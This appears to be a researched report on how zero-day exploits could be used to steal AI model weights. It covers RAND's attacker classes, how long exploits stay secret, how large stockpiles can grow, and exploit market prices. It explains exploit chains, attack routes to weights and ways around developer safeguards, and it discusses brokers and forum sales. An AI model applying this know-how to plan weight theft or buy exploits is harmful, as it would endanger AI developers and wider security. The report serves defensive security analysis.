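# Zero-day exploits and the risk of AI model weight theft: supply, prices, state stockpiles and defences

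## What a zero-day is and how it can lead to stolen model weights

A zero-day is a flaw in software or hardware that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix it. Because no fix exists, an attacker with a zero-day can break into a machine even if its owner has installed every available update. Intelligence agencies, criminal groups and spyware firms all use zero-days. The companies that train the most capable AI models are worthwhile targets because a training run that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars produces a set of files containing the model's weights, and a copy of those files works as well as the original.

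### Flaws, exploits and patches

A company's mail server has to accept messages from anyone on the internet. Its mail program might reserve memory for a sender's name of up to 256 characters but, because the programmer forgot, never check that the name fits. A longer name would then spill into neighbouring memory, where the program stores the address of the instruction it will carry out next. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use, and it may remain in the code for years without causing any trouble.

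Now someone notices it, and composes a message whose sender's name is so long, and so carefully arranged, that the overflow replaces the stored address with one that leads to commands inside the message itself. The server runs them. The message is an *exploit*: working code that turns a vulnerability into an effect. The effect here is *remote code execution*, the running of the attacker's commands on a machine over a network. (Operating systems have long had protections against a trick as simple as this, which is part of the reason that real exploits take skill to write and often need more than one flaw.)

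At this point the attacker can do only what the mail program can do. If the administrator has been careful, the program can read and send mail but cannot alter the operating system or open other people's files. To do those things, the attacker needs a second exploit for another flaw, perhaps in the operating system. Gaining more rights than the first exploit gave is called *privilege escalation*. A series of exploits used to reach a goal that no single one could reach is called an *exploit chain*.

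So far only the attacker knows of the flaw in the mail program, so it is a zero-day. Then another researcher finds it, or a defender catches the attack, and the maker issues a *patch*, a corrected version that checks the length of the name. Once the flaw is disclosed, it is called an *n-day*, where n is the number of days since disclosure. The same exploit still works against companies that haven't installed the patch. Heartbleed, for example, was a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that was disclosed in 2014. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, attackers had reportedly used it for months before then, and many systems remained vulnerable long after a patch was available.

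### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, can run the model without the developer. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the subject, explained in an interview that stealing weights is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). Training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model cost, at the time, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. At that rate, $78 million would have paid for about 12 trillion words of output.

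Stealing the model also lets the thief get around the developer's safeguards. The developer can monitor only requests that pass through its own servers, and further training can remove the refusals it trained into the model. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would soon be out of date. Nevo thought this depended on the kind of harm. In a contest between countries, a copy loses value over time, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. But a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better model appears.

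Getting from a flaw in a mail server to a copy of the weights takes several steps, and an attacker can use zero-days at each of them. Nevo's list includes entering the network, moving between machines, getting past whatever protects the weights themselves, such as encryption or a special device, and staying unnoticed. In the example, the attacker might read an engineer's messages on the mail server, use them to get into the engineer's laptop, and connect from there to the machines that run the model. None of these steps requires a zero-day if a stolen password will work. Unlike someone stealing emails, the attacker must also copy out terabytes of data to take a frontier model's weights, and RAND expects that size to make theft easier to notice or prevent.

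### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), RAND's main report on the subject, examines who could carry out such an operation and how. The team interviewed 32 experts: fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security; six security specialists from government and six from the security industry; four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers; and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and the literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They listed a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for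 cases that are not public.

The team also sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The figures are rough ceilings for each class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the operation starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
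| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive resources |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
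| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two of them. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, while the most capable states reserve OC5 operations for their few highest-priority targets. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who may have little money or hacking skill but already works inside the organisation. RAND groups them together because a robust defence against either requires similar investment.

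Each of the five security levels corresponds to a class of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, one at SL3 syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading states. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that one "could plausibly" claim that such a system stops most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

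### Four routes through software flaws

RAND places software flaws under the heading "Running Unauthorized Code", which has four vectors. It lists them roughly from the easiest and least valuable to the hardest and most valuable.

The cheapest way to break in is to attack systems whose owners have not installed an existing patch. The SamSam ransomware, active from 2015 to 2018, exploited flaws catalogued between 2010 and 2012 and had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch was released. Toolkits such as Metasploit probe systematically for known flaws, so even people with very little expertise can attempt such attacks.

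Other flaws are public, but the vendor has issued no patch or only a partial one, so prompt updating is not enough. Microsoft took months to fully fix ProxyNotShell, a flaw in its Exchange mail server, and attackers exploited it on a large scale in the meantime. PixieFail, a set of flaws in start-up code that many hardware vendors share, became public in January 2024, before all of those vendors had fixed their own versions.

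An attacker can also find or buy individual zero-days. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four, as did Operation Triangulation, which spied on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, has counted an average of about 30 a year since 2014 that attackers were already using before anyone had officially discovered them. RAND treats that figure as a minimum because some go undetected.

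The last vector is direct access to zero-days at scale, where the attacker has a steady supply and doesn't have to find or buy flaws one at a time. A state can get this access by legally requiring researchers to report the flaws they find to the government. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a capable intruder can get similar access by breaking into the channels used to report flaws to vendors. RAND lists this vector separately because an attacker with dozens of zero-days poses a different problem from an attacker with two.

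Nevo and colleagues scored the feasibility of each vector for each class of operation, from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch, on systems not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

### What the scores measure

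Each score from 1 to 5 gives the chance that a single operation of the given class succeeds against an average technology company at SL1, meaning one with only the security measures that everyone has. A score of 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. The score reflects the combined chance that the flaw exists in the target's systems, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so given the cost and risk.

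An attack counts as a "success" here if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it does not deliver them. Running code counts only if it makes the next step possible, so running it on a random office machine with no useful rights does not count. A 5 in the zero-day rows therefore does not mean that a state has a better than 80 percent chance of stealing a given company's model.

On the other hand, the scores are for one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A lone professional with an individual zero-day has a 20 to 40 percent chance of success (a score of 2), so if five such professionals try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 to 92 percent. Assuming independence probably overstates the attackers' chances, since whatever stops the first may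 well stop the rest.

The score for individual zero-days rises from 2 for lone hackers to 4 for organised groups, and the score for zero-days at scale rises from 2 for criminals to 4 for states. RAND also uses these scores to assign protection against each attack vector to a security level. It chooses the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1. By that rule, a company must protect against individual zero-days from SL2 and against zero-days at scale from SL3, well before it tries to stop a state.

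For OC3 and OC4, the table scores individual zero-days higher than reported flaws without a full patch, even though zero-days are harder to obtain. This is probably because a reported flaw is useful only until it is fully patched and only if the target runs the affected product, whereas a group with money and months to spend can look for a zero-day in whatever the target runs.

The figures are approximate. Most of the experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and the team describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, with claims removed where known cases contradicted them. The definitions are also inconsistent. In the note to the table, the scores refer to an arbitrary actor from each class, but in the fuller explanation in the same chapter, they represent the most capable actor. The difference matters for OC3. Under the second definition, the 4 for individual zero-days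 describes a first-rate criminal group, and an unhappy employee with no hacking skill would score far lower.

The figure of 3 for amateurs attacking systems without the latest patches is probably too low by now. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes practice hacking challenges that people with no security expertise can solve in under an hour if they can install the coding agent Claude Code. It concludes that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

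### Flaws in one target and flaws in everyone's software

An attacker can find out which programs and devices a target exposes and look for a flaw in those. Alternatively, the attacker can study software that nearly everybody runs and find a flaw that will probably be useful whoever the target is. RAND calls these target-specific and ubiquitous vulnerabilities. A flaw in the mail server would be target-specific if the company wrote its own mail program. If the company bought a widely used product instead, the same flaw would also expose the other organisations that run it.

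Flaws in widely used software are harder to find, because so many people are looking, and they are worth much more. A large agency pays once to find such a flaw and can then use it repeatedly at very little extra cost. But each use gives somebody a chance to notice the flaw and report it, and the resulting patch would make it useless for every other operation. The agency therefore has a reason to save it for important targets, which could well include the weights of a leading AI model.

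Widely used software also has serious flaws. OpenSSL is among the most closely watched programs, yet researchers reported 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in it over nine years. Attackers who exploit such widespread flaws without restraint can do enormous damage. The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and estimates of the cost of the NotPetya attack exceed $10 billion.

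The division is one of method, and the same flaw can fall on either side. RAND classes Operation Triangulation under target-specific vulnerabilities because the attackers specifically targeted Kaspersky's staff, but the flaws they used were in the iPhone, a mass-market product. An AI developer whose employees use ordinary phones and browsers is exposed to the same flaws as everyone else who uses them.

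### The dispute over zero-days at scale

Nevo and colleagues report that the experts largely agreed about software attacks in general, but had many differing opinions about direct access to zero-days at scale and about side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or timing. Opinions also diverged more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The 4 and the 5 at the end of the bottom row are therefore probably the least certain numbers in the table, and they matter most for a company worried about states.

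Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this claim, but if it is true, an estimate of such attacks based only on public cases would be too low.

RAND's next report in the series, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), no longer lists direct access to zero-days at scale as an attack vector. The report extends the framework from weights to the know-how behind them, such as training methods and architectures. It keeps the five classes of operation and the nine categories, and lists 44 vectors. Only three of these involve running unauthorized code: flaws with a patch, flaws without a full patch, and individual zero-days. To be listed, a vector had to pass several tests, including that it required its own security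 measures and that professionals could clearly distinguish it from the others. Access at scale may have failed one of these tests because it is in a sense just many individual zero-days, but this is a guess.

The omission does not overturn the 2024 assessment for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present their levels as an extension of the weight levels, and a developer that wants to protect its know-how must first meet a suitable level for its models. Know-how is also stored differently from weights. It sits on researchers' laptops and in their messages, so one exploit on one workstation may be enough to steal it. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers behind several barriers, and a thief who has to break through them one after another has much more use for a large supply of zero-days.

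## How long unknown vulnerabilities survive and how large a stockpile can grow

The size of an attacker's stockpile of zero-days depends on how many the attacker acquires each year and how long each one stays secret. Outsiders can rarely measure either, because holders don't publish lists of their zero-days. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) is an exception, as it analyses the records of 207 exploits that one private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. Those records predate the use of AI systems to hunt for flaws, and such systems may since have shortened the time that flaws stay secret.

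### From discovery to disclosure

Researchers look for flaws by reading code or running a fuzzer, a program that feeds junk data to software until it crashes. The exploit developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed usually took two weeks to three months to find a flaw worth exploiting. The developer then has to trace the crash to its cause, learn to trigger it reliably, and write code that works on every version a customer might want to attack.

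Developers often turn a flaw into a working exploit quickly. In the group's records, the median time from discovery was 22 days, and 71 percent of exploits were ready within 31 days. About one in ten took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. Some exploits worked in the laboratory but not reliably elsewhere, and developers sometimes set a flaw aside until a customer wanted it. A finished exploit may also go unused. One team told Ablon and Bogart that 99 percent of its exploits went to customers, while another put the share at about half.

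The secret can end in several ways. By March 2016, the 207 exploits had reached the following states:

| State | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Publicly unknown, in software that the vendor still maintains ("living") | 66 |
| Publicly unknown, in software that the vendor has abandoned, so no patch will come ("immortal") | 13 |
| Found by outsiders, with a security patch or advisory | 69 |
| Found by outsiders and discussed in public, but not recognised as a security flaw | 6 |
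| Disclosed by the group itself | 8 |
| Removed from newer versions by an unrelated change to the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

When an unrelated code change removes a flaw, the exploit still works on older versions. The researchers interviewed said they lost most of their exploits to such changes and fewer to rediscovery. The group's own records suggest the opposite, since outsiders found 75 flaws and unrelated changes removed 21. None of the researchers thought a customer's use of an exploit had exposed it, but sellers seldom learn what their customers do with one.

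### Measuring the lifetimes

Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. They treat its collection as a stand-in for a state's because some of its researchers had worked for states and states use many of its products. They did not receive another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. These came mostly from the later years and were probably still secret, so leaving them out may have made the collection's exploits look slightly shorter-lived than they were.

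This study measures a flaw's life from the day the group judged it worth exploiting to the day an outsider made it public. Three analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the rest of the web for signs of each flaw. They counted a flaw as dead if anyone had described it publicly, even as an ordinary bug.

Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still alive or had been found by outsiders. Of these, 63 had died and 64 were still alive when the data ended. Leaving out the living exploits would have made lifetimes look too short, so they counted each exploit for as long as it was under observation, which is the standard way medical researchers handle patients who outlive a study. By this method, they estimated that a quarter of exploits die within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three quarters within 9.53 years.

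The mean is harder to estimate because it depends on how long the surviving exploits will last. Ablon and Bogart extended the curve with a mathematical model and got 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. Their summary wrongly describes this interval as the likely life of any given exploit. The interval measures uncertainty about the mean, and under their model fewer than one exploit in five would die between those two ages.

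The study found no property of a flaw that reliably predicted a long life. Exploits that work remotely, without prior access to the machine, had an estimated mean life of 5.1 years, compared with 7.6 years for those that need such access. So few exploits in each group had reached the end of their lives that the difference could be chance.

### A constant risk of death

The model assumes that a flaw's risk of exposure is the same at every age. If the yearly risk, or hazard, is *h*, the share of flaws still secret after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the mean life is 1/*h*. The hazard is the number of flaws exposed divided by the total time under observation. The rows of the study's life table add up to about 434 years of observation. With 63 flaws exposed, the hazard is 0.145 a year and the mean life is 6.9 years.

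| | Observed | Constant hazard, mean 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter dead by | 1.51 years | 1.98 years |
| Half dead by | 5.07 years | 4.78 years |
| Three quarters dead by | 9.53 years | 9.57 years |
| Dead within the first year | 21% | 13% |

The close match in the third row is weak evidence, because only three exploits were still under observation after nine years and the death of one of them determined the observed figure. The model fits worse at the start of the curve, where there is far more data. It predicts that about 17 exploits would die in the first year, but 26 did. After that, the loss was about 11 percent a year. A flaw that survives its first year is therefore somewhat safer to hold than a new one, although Ablon and Bogart judge the hazard steady enough for their purpose.

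The 6.9-year average also excludes flaws that code changes removed. An attacker whose targets always run the latest version would lose those flaws too, so the average life would be shorter.

### What the 5.7 percent measures

Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year. This is less than half of the 13 percent that a mean life of 6.9 years implies, but the two figures were calculated differently.

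*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's slides for a talk on the report, describes how to calculate the median percentage of a collection of flaws that dies in a given interval, such as 365 days. New flaws are added to the collection as the group finds them. At the end of each interval, the percentage that has died is recorded and those flaws are removed. This is repeated until the data run out. The median was 5.76 percent for 365-day intervals and 0.87 percent for 90-day intervals. A single interval covering all 14 years gave 40 percent.

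Much of the gap comes from the denominator, which includes the whole collection, even immortal flaws, flaws that code changes had removed and flaws of uncertain status. Most of these stay in the count because the procedure removes only dead flaws. In a typical year, 48 percent of the total were clearly living. Dividing the deaths by just the living and newly dead flaws raises the yearly figure from 5.76 percent to about 11 percent.

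Taking the median lowers the result further, because it gives no extra weight to very bad years. The yearly percentages in the study's chart range from zero to about 23 and average roughly 8. The effect is stronger in the 90-day figure, since four quarters at 0.87 percent would add up to a loss of only 3.4 percent a year. The result is also lower because a flaw found partway through an interval has only the remaining time to become public.

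Some of these deaths were also not rediscoveries. The total reaches 40 percent only by including the eight flaws that BUSBY disclosed itself. The survival figure of about 13 percent a year is the better guide to how fast an attacker's set of exploits would stop working.

### How large a stockpile can grow

Errata Security's *Some notes on the RAND 0day report* (2017), a blog post that otherwise praises the study, objects to the word "stockpile" as an activists' term that implies a large reserve. Here the word means only the zero-days that one actor holds and keeps secret at a given time.

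Suppose an attacker acquires *A* flaws a year and currently holds *S*. Each year the attacker gains *A* and loses *hS*. The stock stops growing when the two are equal, which gives

*S* = *A*/*h* = *A* × *L*,

where *L* is the mean life. An attacker who acquires ten flaws a year, each lasting 6.9 years on average, will end up with 69. The confidence interval for the mean life puts the figure between 54 and 88. If flaws last only one year, the same effort sustains a stock of ten. The formula doesn't require a constant hazard, only a steady rate of acquisition and a stable mean life.

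A stockpile of long-lived flaws also takes a long time to reach its full size. Starting from nothing, the attacker in the example would have about 36 flaws after five years and 53 after ten, assuming the chance of losing each flaw stays constant over time.

BUSBY's history allows a rough check of the constant hazard. Ablon and Bogart's chart of its finds adds up to 194 flaws from 2002 to 2015, about 14 a year. If the constant hazard applied to each year's finds, 82 would have survived to March 2016. The group had 79 living or immortal flaws, not counting those of uncertain status. The hazard comes from largely the same flaws, so this is not an independent test, but the count shows that one private group could accumulate dozens of zero-days. Nevo and colleagues treat a supply on that scale as a separate attack vector.

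Not all of the 207 exploits would help against a particular AI developer. They affected products from 64 vendors, although Microsoft and Linux together accounted for 94. About 14 percent of the entries never got past a proof of concept, code that shows a flaw can be exploited but isn't ready for use.

An exploit chain stops working when any one of its exploits does. If three separate flaws each last 6.9 years on average, a chain that needs all three lasts 2.3 years on average, unless the attacker can replace the exploit that fails. Spare exploits greatly reduce the risk of losing access. An attacker with three independent exploits for the same product has about a 0.25 percent chance of losing all of them within a year.

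In practice the losses are not independent. When somebody publishes a flaw, many other researchers search the same part of the code for more. Security researchers did this with font-handling flaws after they learned that Stuxnet had used one, and essentially eliminated the whole class. Ablon and Bogart identified 24 BUSBY exploits whose flaws were very close to one that somebody else had disclosed. Thirteen were dead by 2016, and nine were still alive.

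### Higher rates of rediscovery

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public bug reports instead of a private collection. They gathered 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many of the flaws had been reported by at least two independent parties. The share was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. It was 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, but that figure is based on only 57 records, and the project did not always record second discoveries. For example, two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

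These are corrected figures. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* two mistakes in the version they had published that July. The team had trusted labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates even when the same person or automated system had submitted both, so it later checked them by hand. Herr and colleagues had also suggested in the July version that rediscovery of flaws held by the US National Security Agency might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this from the revision because no public research showed what government-held flaws are like.

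Herr and colleagues dispute the RAND study's finding that outsiders rediscover only about 6 percent of flaws within a year. Using the survival figure of 13 percent a year instead removes most of the disagreement, since it falls within Herr and colleagues' range of 10.8 to 21.9 percent. This match may be partly luck, because the flaws in their data did not stay open to rediscovery for a full year. Once a vendor publishes a patch, people have little reason to report the flaw again.

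For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. After three months, outsiders had reported 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws a second time, compared with 0.87 percent over 90 days in the RAND study. If Chrome's first-month rate of 6.9 percent had continued, a flaw would have gone about 14 months on average before being rediscovered. The rate fell after the first month, but patches also ended the counting of repeat reports, so the data don't show how much of the fall was due to slower rediscovery.

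The main reason to expect lower rediscovery rates for a state's stockpile is that it holds different flaws. Public reports include many that an ordinary bug hunter can find, whereas an intelligence agency selects flaws for use in operations. Figures that the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues are consistent with this. Second reports were least common for the most severe flaws, at 16.9 percent, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 percent for the next two severity levels.

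Herr and colleagues reply that nobody outside RAND can check this, because the BUSBY data are secret. They also note that dates were available for only about 127 flaws, or nine per year of the study. Ablon and Bogart themselves say their results apply only to similar collections. RAND analysts who later modelled exploit decay for the US Marine Corps also had trouble with the number and quality of public sources on lifespans.

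### Shorter lives in the exploit trade

Exploit sellers tend to aim for a lifespan of about a year. One team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were content if an exploit stayed secret for at least 12 months. The team preferred code changes to eliminate its flaws after 18 months, so that it could sell replacements. These are only preferences, and an exploit may well stay secret for five years.

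The nine exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders are more direct evidence. By 2016, code changes had removed two of the flaws, and the other seven had died at an average age of 1.4 years. That average is low partly because BUSBY bought five of them in 2014 or later, so they could not have been very old by March 2016. But all seven did die, and at least one person besides the buyer knows about any flaw that has been offered for sale. An attacker who relies on buying exploits may therefore have to acquire them several times as fast as one who finds them in-house to hold the same number.

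The possible stockpiles differ widely depending on which evidence one uses:

| Basis for the mean life | Mean life | Stock at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's 10.8%, read as a yearly loss | 8.7 years | 87 |
| BUSBY's exploits, survival model | 6.9 years | 69 |
| Android's 21.9%, read as a yearly loss | 4.0 years | 40 |
| Flaws that BUSBY bought and that died | 1.4 years | 14 |
| Chrome's first-month rate, if it continued | 1.2 years | 12 |
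| The minimum that satisfied one seller's customers | 1 year | 10 |

The second row probably best fits a capable state that finds its own flaws, because it is the only row based on a collection assembled for that kind of use. The lower rows fit a buyer better.

### Discovery by a rival

Ablon and Bogart wanted to know how often two hostile states hold the same flaw, but they had data from only one side. They used public disclosure as a substitute for discovery by a rival, which they call a "weak assumption". A rival that finds a flaw has strong reason to keep it secret, so Ablon and Bogart's data can still list that flaw as "living".

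The true overlap could be higher than the public figures suggest, because secret teams may study the same products with similar methods. It could also be lower, because a team that already has a few exploits for a product has little reason to look for more. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that others found one of its flaws less than once a year, but a team would normally learn of such a discovery only if the other finder made it public.

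Uncertainty about how often others secretly rediscover a flaw matters most to a government deciding whether it is safe to keep the flaw secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that a US review would rarely vote to disclose a flaw if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws survive long enough, but the RAND data cannot establish how rare secret rediscovery is. The uncertainty matters less for the size of a stockpile, because a flaw that two agencies know about still works for both until someone exposes it. Each agency could hold dozens of working exploits, many of them the same, and public records would not show the overlap.

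## What exploits cost and which attackers can afford them

An attacker who does not find a zero-day can try to buy one. In 2024, RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, and brokers now publicly offer several times the top of that range for the best phone exploits. Exploits for the servers and firewalls in a company network are cheaper. Most public offers and forum listings for them are between $80,000 and $500,000, which a well-funded criminal group could afford.

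### How a sale works

Usually, a researcher finds the flaw, a broker buys the exploit and turns it into a finished product, and an intelligence or military agency buys that product, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*. The researcher first tells the broker which versions of which product the exploit works on, whether the victim has to click on anything, what access rights it gives and how often it fails, without revealing the exploit itself. The broker then offers a provisional price.

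One side of an exploit sale also has to trust the other. An exploit is information, so a buyer who tests it before paying can keep a copy and refuse to pay. A buyer who pays first may get code that doesn't work, or that several other customers already have. Loeb (2016) describes a high level of distrust in the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose files leaked in 2015. On criminal forums, a third party can hold the money until the buyer has tested the exploit. Kaspersky's *Dark deals*, a set of conference slides, shows a post by a team that offered to pay this way. The team wanted exploits for Fortinet and Cisco products and promised a "good budget".

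Buyers and sellers have little price information, so offers for the same exploit can differ widely. In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller described trying to sell a Linux exploit to the US government. One agency offered $10,000, which Miller declined. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and the two sides settled on $50,000 without that condition. The figures appear in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices.

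The price also depends on exclusivity. In an exclusive sale, the researcher promises not to sell the exploit to anyone else, though the buyer can't easily check that the promise has been kept. A non-exclusive exploit is cheaper, but each additional customer makes it more likely that somebody will notice it. Hacking Team bought three non-exclusive exploits for Adobe's Flash player from a Russian researcher, Vitaliy Toropov, for $39,000 to $45,000 each.

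Paying in instalments gives the buyer some protection, because the buyer can stop paying if the software vendor patches the flaw in the meantime. Hacking Team paid for one of the Flash exploits in monthly parts of 50, 25 and 25 percent, and for another in parts of 60, 20 and 20 percent. A patch destroys most of an exploit's value. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, an earlier study of criminal forums, found that prices drop drastically once a patch exists.

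An honest seller loses little by agreeing to this. Suppose that flaws last a year on average and that the risk of exposure is constant. The chance that a flaw stays secret for one month is then e^(−1/12), or 92 percent, and for two months it is 85 percent. With parts of 50, 25 and 25 percent, the seller can expect to receive

0.5 + 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.94,

or 94 percent of the agreed price. A seller who secretly offers the same exploit to many customers makes early discovery more likely, and risks losing half the money.

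Some brokers arrange sales without ever owning the exploit, and typically take 15 to 17 percent of the price. In 2012, for example, a broker known as the Grugq sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000 and took 15 percent, leaving the developer with $212,500.

### Bounties, brokers and forums

A researcher who finds a serious flaw can report it to the vendor for a reward, sell it to a broker who serves governments, or advertise it on a criminal forum.

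Vendors pay for reports of flaws so that they can fix them. Apple has doubled its highest reward to $2 million, for an exploit chain that takes over a device without any action by the user (a "zero-click" chain). It pays up to $1 million if the user has to click once. Bonuses can more than double the top reward, according to the announcement quoted in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025). Most rewards are far smaller. Google's record in 2022 was $605,000, for a chain of five Android flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws in many companies' products and reports them to the vendors, normally pays between $500 and $150,000.

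Brokers pay more because they keep the flaw secret. Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, announced a $30 million buying programme in 2024, offering up to $9 million for a zero-click chain delivered by text message (SecurityWeek, *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*). Its payments start at $10,000 (SC Media, *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*). The highest known offer is from Operation Zero, a Russian broker under US sanctions since February 2026. In 2023 it raised its price for complete iPhone and Android chains from $200,000 to as much as $20 million, and said the end user was "a non-NATO country" (SecurityWeek, *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*). People still often cite Zerodium's $2.5 million offer for Android exploits, but the company appears to have closed in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

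Anyone with money can try to buy an exploit on a forum. *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), by the security company Positive Technologies, describes listings from May. Those that gave a price ranged from $75,000 to $200,000. Kaspersky analysed just over 20 listings and found an average price of about $100,000 for remote code execution exploits and $60,000 for privilege escalation exploits, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*.

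TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects Crowdfense's published prices and the prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into fully updated products and the organisers then report the flaws. The table lists some of these alongside Apple's rewards and the forum prices.

| Target | Reward or prize for reporting it | Crowdfense's offer | Forum asking price |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | Up to $2 million | $5–7 million | – |
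| iPhone, chain through the Safari browser | Up to $1 million | $2.5–3.5 million | $17,000 |
| Escape from a virtual machine | $150,000–250,000 | $500,000 | – |
| WordPress, remote code execution | – | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| Outlook, remote code execution | – | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Exchange mail server, remote code execution | – | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Windows, privilege escalation | $30,000–90,000 | $100,000 | About $60,000 (average for all products) |
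| Fortinet or Cisco device, remote code execution | – | $100,000 | – |

The bottom row covers Fortinet and Cisco firewalls and similar devices, which stand between a company's network and the internet, so control of one can give an attacker a way in. Crowdfense offers 50 to 70 times that row's price for a zero-click iPhone chain. TrendAI considers flaws in such "edge" devices underpriced for the access they provide, and attractive to states because losing one costs little. TrendAI runs the Zero Day Initiative and sells security products, so it has an interest in the matter. The price may also be low just because these flaws are easy to find. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) argues that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price and that its value depends on what someone can expect to gain by using it. On that view, a $100,000 firewall exploit could be worth far more to a thief who wants an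 AI developer's files.

### Sales, offers and asking prices

The best evidence of what exploits cost comes from completed sales, and few of these are public. *Confirmed Historical Prices* includes the following:

| Sale | Price paid |
|---|---|
| Windows privilege escalation, exclusive, to Hacking Team, 2014 | $95,000 (asking price $150,000) |
| Adobe Reader exploit, exclusive, to Hacking Team, 2014–2015 | $80,500 (asking price $100,000) |
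| Adobe Reader exploit with a second exploit for the operating system's core, to Hacking Team, 2014 | About $200,000 |
| Tool for getting past the passcode of an iPhone 5C, to the FBI, 2016 | $900,000 |
| Eight exploits stolen from a US defence contractor, to Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total |

Even these figures differ in quality. The Operation Zero figure comes from a criminal case, the Hacking Team figures from leaked emails, and the FBI figure from newspaper reporting. Most are about ten years old, and vendors have since made phones and browsers much harder to break into.

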